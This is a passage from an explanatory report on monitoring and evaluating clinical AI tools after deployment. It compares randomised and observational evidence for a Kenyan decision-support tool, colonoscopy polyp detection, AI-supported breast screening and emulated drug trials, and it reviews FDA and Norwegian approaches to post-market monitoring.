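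The alarm has several possible explanations. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and perhaps their general health, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The change in drug practice could have altered which patients went untreated, and therefore the bias, without making the predictions worse. Nobody knows the true untreated risks, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

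### Error guarantees and the cause of an alarm

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. They describe current checks as manual, sporadic and reactive, and argue for formal tests with stated error rates.

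The first stage of their plan tests for changes in the data, such as older patients, a higher rate of readmission, or a new relationship between the inputs and the outcome. The second tests whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerable margin since launch or fallen below a fixed minimum. Because averages can hide a decline in one group, they also propose testing whether the model's errors now affect different kinds of patients. They prefer such tests to letting a model update itself continually, which makes it hard to establish which version caused a problem and can cause the model to adjust to random fluctuations.

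A test's guaranteed error rate applies only to the quantity it tests. In the main example, the recorded PPV falls from 38% in the silent deployment to 29% after launch, only because clinicians act on the score. With 400 flagged patients in each period, a correct test would still detect a decline, with a p-value of about 0.003. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not fully causal. Their tests suit a diagnostic algorithm whose outcome is fixed before anyone acts, provided that staff check enough cases regardless of the algorithm's result. If a prediction prompts treatment, the hospital has to adjust for the effect of that treatment before testing.

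Other methods are meant to identify the cause of a change. One listed by Fybish and Susnjak, CB-PDD, is designed to determine whether the model itself or an outside factor caused a shift in the data. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest repeating their randomised test at intervals, because the influence of predictions on outcomes may change. If the hospital ran the test on two groups of 211 in every 4,000 flagged patients, a change just after one round could go unnoticed until over 3,500 more patients had been flagged.

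The way outcomes are recorded can also change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends regularly testing the automated judges that assess clinical systems' output on a fixed set of cases labelled by clinicians. A different result on those cases points to a change in the judge. Because old cases may not resemble current ones, clinicians should also review new cases. A hospital could use the same checks on a program that decides which readmissions were unplanned.

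### What regulators have asked for

The US FDA's main document on monitoring was still a draft in May 2026. According to Chen (2026), a consultant's guide, the agency published the draft in January 2025, and it was the agency's first to cover AI devices from initial design through to monitoring after release. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, interprets it to mean that the FDA expects developers to monitor performance for problems such as drift. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, which has lower priority than its A-list. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

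FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes in advance how it will change an AI device and check the result. Such a plan makes it easier to tell which version of an algorithm produced which records.

The FDA has mostly asked questions about monitoring. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes a request for views on topics including barriers, incentives and the protection of patients' data. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which also asked about monitoring after release. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Yesil's (2026) *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* reported in December that the agency had authorised over 1,600 AI devices, had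 no central way to track them after release, and had now awarded a contract for a tracking system.

Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, makes the organisations that use AI responsible for monitoring it. It advises them to set up measures to detect and investigate changes in a system's behaviour, and to monitor technical infrastructure, clinical benefit and security together.

Critics disagree about how much monitoring to require. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning* (2026), a law article, calls monitoring under current systems inadequate. Stanford University's HAI institute notes that many radiology tools are used with limited means of checking their performance, and suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, warns against rules that raise costs where variation in an AI's output does not endanger patients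 or reduce its clinical value.

A requirement to monitor for drift would not specify the estimand. A manufacturer could meet it with a chart of the recorded PPV, which would raise an alarm because clinicians follow the algorithm. It could also use a chart of untreated patients, which could miss a decline among those whom clinicians always treat. Feng and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA but do not speak for it, recommend documenting for users how a monitoring procedure performs. For the weighted chart in the readmission example, the documentation would include the 10% chance of a false alarm, the reliance on exchangeability and the 1,200 flagged patients needed to detect a 20-point fall.

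## Comparing the results of the two kinds of study

Documentation like this describes how a method behaves when its assumptions hold. To learn how often they hold in practice, evaluators can compare observational and randomised results for the same tool or kind of tool. Confounding in the records is one possible reason for disagreement. The studies may also differ in their patients, the outcome measured, how much clinicians used the tool, or who knew that it was on.

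### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Two studies of AI Consult, a tool from the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, seem to disagree. The tool checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice when it finds a problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* covered 39,849 visits in early 2025 and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and in 2.0% of the others.

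Both studies randomised which clinicians were shown the tool, so the clinicians' own choices about using it can't explain the difference in results. The first study is subtitled "A Real-World Study" and could be mistaken for an observational study that a trial later overturned, but Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to get the tool. Both studies used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long overtaken.

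The headline results differ mainly because they describe different outcomes. The studies largely agree when compared on the same kinds of outcome.

| | Early 2025 study | April to July 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' ratings of the visit notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high; odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high |
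| What happened to patients | 3.8% not feeling better after eight days, against 4.3% without the tool (not significant) | Treatment failure in 2.2%, against 2.0%; adjusted odds ratio 0.77, with an interval of 0.55 to 1.08 (not significant) |

Better decisions may have had too small an effect on patients for either study to detect. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If the tool prevented 13% of failures, the rate would fall only to 1.74%, and a trial with the same power would need about 64,000 patients in each group to detect this. That is 2.6 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, well within the range compatible with the trial's results, from 13 fewer to 1 more.

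The ratings may also overstate the tool's benefit, because the doctors judged care from the notes and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. A clinician who asked the right questions but didn't write down the answers would look careless. By the end of the 2025 study, a typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The largest improvement was a 32% fall in history-taking errors, where a fuller note would help most. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead of doctors, the fall in treatment errors was 22% instead of 13%. The researchers suggest that this may be because AI Consult also uses a language model to judge notes, so clinicians learn to write notes that such models rate highly.

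Patients' behaviour can mislead in the other direction. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. If the tool leads a clinician not to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic, the patient may therefore be less satisfied. This could also add to the trial's count of treatment failures, which included patients who returned with unresolved symptoms.

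The trial's raw rates slightly favour the clinicians without the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio favours those with it, probably because the two groups' patients were split differently between clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the comparison group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. In a hypothetical example, treatment fails in 4% of patients without the tool and 3% with it at one clinic, and in 2% and 1% at another. If 800 of 1,000 patients in the tool group attend the first clinic, and 800 of 1,000 in the comparison group attend the second, treatment fails for 26 patients with the tool and 24 without it, although the tool helps in both clinics. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and clinician, as they had planned.

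Uptake also differed between the studies. In February 2025, before Penda began coaching clinicians to use the tool, treatment errors were only 4% lower with it, and the confidence interval included no effect. They were 13% lower after Penda appointed champions in each clinic and told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* attributes the improvement to the coaching, but Penda had also made the tool faster, and clinicians had had a month's practice. The trial added no incentives. Its expert panel judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%.

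Finally, the trial started four days after the earlier study ended. Penda employed a little over 100 clinicians, so many probably took part in both, and some in the trial's comparison group may have just spent 11 weeks using the tool. During those weeks, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they were learning to avoid common mistakes. If they kept those habits, the trial would understate the tool's benefit relative to care from clinicians who had never used it. Spillover between colleagues in the same clinic would have a similar effect.

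### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Computer-aided detection marks possible growths on the live video. Most studies measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Randomised trials have mostly favoured the tools. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, a review, cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which the detection rate rose from 36.7% to 44.7%. The risk ratio (the rate with the tool divided by the rate without it) was 1.21.

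Two meta-analyses of non-randomised studies produced almost the same estimate, but only the first found a significant improvement. Wei, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy in Real-World Clinical Practice*, pooled 12 studies and found a risk ratio of 1.13 (interval 1.01 to 1.28). Patel and colleagues pooled eight and found a ratio of 1.11 (0.97 to 1.28), according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Falls Short in Real-World Practice*. Both intervals include the trials' 1.21. When Wei and colleagues left out two studies published only as abstracts, their ratio also fell to 1.11 and was no longer significant.

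The results of the individual studies differ much more than the two averages do. In the largest study that Wei and colleagues included, from Israel, the detection rate fell from 35% before the tool was introduced to 30% with it. In a small one from Hong Kong, it rose from 37% to 53%. Patel and colleagues found that a third of the studies they included favoured colonoscopy without the tool, whereas no trial in an earlier meta-analysis did.

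The two kinds of study clearly conflict for one device, GI Genius. Four published non-randomised studies give a risk ratio of 0.96 (interval 0.85 to 1.07). *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 randomised trials of various systems and gives a risk ratio of 1.15 for this device (interval 1.08 to 1.22).

Lack of blinding may have inflated the trial results. Patel and colleagues think that doctors in a trial feel pressure to demonstrate a benefit, so they might inspect the bowel more carefully when the tool is on. Wei and colleagues add that many trials used expert doctors and included only patients whose bowels were well prepared. The non-randomised studies have their own weakness, since ten of the 12 that Wei and colleagues pooled used only earlier patients as the comparison group.

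Randomised trials in ordinary practice help to separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the design. Several found little benefit:

- *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports detection rates of 38.4% with a tool and 37.7% without it at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada.
- A trial in German private practices also found similar rates, according to ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026).
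- Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, studied 1,356 people in places where doctors already found many adenomas. The tool did no worse than ordinary colonoscopy, and detection rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup.

Randomisation alone therefore doesn't produce a large benefit. But these trials were small. The first analysed 497 people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points worse to 9 points better, which includes the 8-point gain in the pooled trials.

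In a much larger study, the US Veterans Health Administration supplied devices to randomly selected hospitals (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*). According to Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, the study covered over 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 facilities that received GI Genius and 97 that did not. Detection rose significantly among doctors of all skill levels. The same device can therefore help in routine care, so the weak comparison groups in the earlier studies may account for some of their disappointing results.

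### What else changes over time

A before-and-after study attributes every change between two periods to the tool. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* describes an example from 2026. Butt and colleagues used US health records to compare patients who had a colonoscopy in 2015–2019 with those who had one in 2022–2025, when AI tools were spreading. They matched more than 1.5 million patients in each period on characteristics such as age and other illnesses. The recorded adenoma rate rose from 1.8% to 3.6%, and the rate of cancers diagnosed 6 to 36 months after the colonoscopy fell from 0.21% to 0.11%.

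The study grouped patients by date, whether or not their doctor used AI. In the trials, AI raised detection by a fifth. Even if every doctor in the later period had used it, an increase of that size would have lifted the rate from 1.8% to only about 2.2%, so other changes must account for most of the rise. Butt mentions quality improvement programmes, greater awareness of detection targets and new guidelines on repeat examinations. The way hospitals record adenomas may also have changed. Detection rates in the trials were around 40%, so these records seem to miss most adenomas, and slightly more complete recording could double the figure.

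The fall in cancers could partly reflect shorter follow-up. When the results appeared in spring 2026, a patient examined in mid-2025 had less than a year of follow-up, whereas one examined in 2017 had the full 36 months. Unless the analysis allowed for this, it would have counted fewer cancers in the later period even if nothing else had changed. Butt describes the result as an association in time and doesn't claim that AI caused it.

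An interrupted time series is a partial remedy. Instead of comparing two averages, the evaluator measures the outcome every month, fits a trend to the months before the tool arrived and checks whether later months depart from it. A simple version is

Y(t) = a + b × t + c × A(t) + d × A(t) × (t − T)

where Y(t) is the detection rate in month t, T is the month in which the tool arrives, and A(t) is 0 before then and 1 afterwards. The existing trend is b, the sudden jump when the tool arrives is c, and the change in the trend is d.

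Suppose a clinic's detection rate rises by half a percentage point every month because of better training, from 30% in month 1 to 35.5% in month 12. The clinic introduces the tool in month 13, which adds 2 points, and the earlier trend continues. A before-and-after comparison of the two years shows a gain of 8 points, from an average of about 33% to 41%. A time series analysis separates this gain into 6 points from the trend and 2 from the tool.

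The method can't separate the tool's effect from that of anything else that begins in the same month, such as a new training course. A second series from clinics that didn't install the tool helps, because a change that affects all clinics would appear there too. The evaluator also needs a clear start date, since gradual uptake produces no jump. Results from neighbouring months tend to be similar, so an analysis that treats them as independent will overstate its precision.

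### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Two large studies of AI in breast screening, one randomised and one observational, found effects in the same direction. Both took place in countries where two radiologists read each mammogram as standard practice.

The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading or AI-supported reading. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do.

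The German study, PRAIM, included 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). For each examination, radiologists chose whether to use software that displayed the AI's output. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists submitted their report in that software.

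The choice of software depended partly on the AI's label. The AI labelled 57% of examinations "normal", and radiologists could see that label in their worklist before choosing. Some read the normal examinations in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, because it had features the AI software lacked at first and because sharing software with colleagues made doubtful cases easier to discuss. The AI group therefore contained fewer women likely to have cancer, which made the tool look less useful than it was. The researchers learned about this from users during the study and had to change their analysis plan.

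The published counts show how much this matters.

| | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled normal: cancers / examinations | 20 / 154,891 | 25 / 107,164 |
| Not labelled normal: cancers / examinations | 1,659 / 105,848 | 1,177 / 93,915 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000, if both groups had the same share of normal labels | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Cancers per 1,000, after the study's full adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |

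In the raw records, cancer detection was 8% higher with AI. Giving both groups the same share of exams labelled normal raised the difference to 23%. Eisemann and colleagues also adjusted for which radiologists read the images, and their final estimate was 17.6%, with an interval of 5.7% to 30.8%. The rate at which women were recalled for further tests was higher with AI in the raw records (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) but slightly lower after adjustment (37.4 against 38.3). Radiologists who recalled more women probably also used the AI software more.

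Some pairs of radiologists almost always used the AI software and others hardly ever did, so inverse propensity weighting would have produced very large weights. The researchers compared several methods in a simulation and chose overlap weighting. This weights each examination read with AI by its probability of having been read without AI, and each examination read without AI by its probability of having been read with it. If a pair used AI 95% of the time, each examination they read without it would have a weight of 20 under inverse propensity weighting, but 0.95 under overlap weighting, where no weight can exceed 1. However, the result mainly describes examinations that had a reasonable chance of being read either with or without AI, and is less informative about radiologists who almost always or almost never used it.

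The estimate barely changed when the researchers also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round. Their placebo analysis, a type of test that Tjandra and colleagues recommend, gave a difference of 0.8%. The researchers took this as a sign that no confounding remained, but the interval for that difference ran from −9.9% to 11.6%.

The normal label is also a crude measure of suspicion. Among examinations without it, the AI rated 3.7% as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the comparison group. Differences between radiologists' patients may explain this gap. If they don't, the study slightly overstates the benefit. Researchers from Vara, which makes the tool, took part in the study.

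MASAI's 29% is within PRAIM's confidence interval, which is reassuring. However, this is weak evidence that PRAIM's adjustment was exactly right, because the interval is wide and the studies used AI differently. In MASAI, AI could replace one of the two radiologists, whereas in PRAIM two radiologists read every examination.

Finding more cancers helps women only if those cancers would otherwise have caused harm. One way to check is to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports MASAI's final results after two years of follow-up. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's goal of showing that the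 rate with AI was at most 20% higher. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. But there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI (82 against 93), and about 33 fewer even at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Many of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or never have caused illness. Sensitivity can't distinguish these possibilities, because it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones.

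PRAIM's results of January 2025 leave the same question open, because the researchers needed two to three more years of follow-up to count interval cancers. AI helped to find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, of which about 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that hasn't spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so.

Results can also differ between stored and live data, as in the silent deployments described earlier. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a Google system detected more cancers than the first radiologist on 115,973 past mammograms. When the researchers then ran it silently at 12 sites, the new images differed enough from the old ones that they had to recalibrate the system's threshold.

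### Emulated drug trials

Each of these comparisons involves only a few studies. Drug research has a larger and more systematic comparison, RCT DUPLICATE. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2023) used US insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials through target trial emulation.

The correlation between the trial and emulation results was 0.82. In 24 of the 32 pairs (75%), the two agreed on whether the effect was statistically significant. Even two trials of the same drug can disagree by chance. If the drug works and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect, they will agree on significance only 68% of the time.

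Agreement depended on how closely the claims data could reproduce the trial. For the 16 emulations the researchers judged to be close, the correlation between trial and claims results was 0.93, and 15 pairs agreed on statistical significance. For the other 16, the correlation was 0.53 and nine pairs agreed. Some of those trials started treatment in hospital, where insurance claims don't list each drug, or made patients stop a medicine they were already taking. An emulation of such a trial addresses a somewhat different question, so a different result isn't necessarily due to confounding. However, the researchers divided the emulations into these groups after seeing the results. They had also chosen the 32 trials partly because claims data seemed able to reproduce them, so agreement would probably be lower for trials picked at random.

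Records of algorithm use are often harder to work with than drug claims, because they may not show whether the clinician read the score. PRAIM could correct for radiologists' choices about when to use the AI because the software had stored a prediction for every woman, even when her radiologists never saw it, and because the radiologists had explained how they chose.
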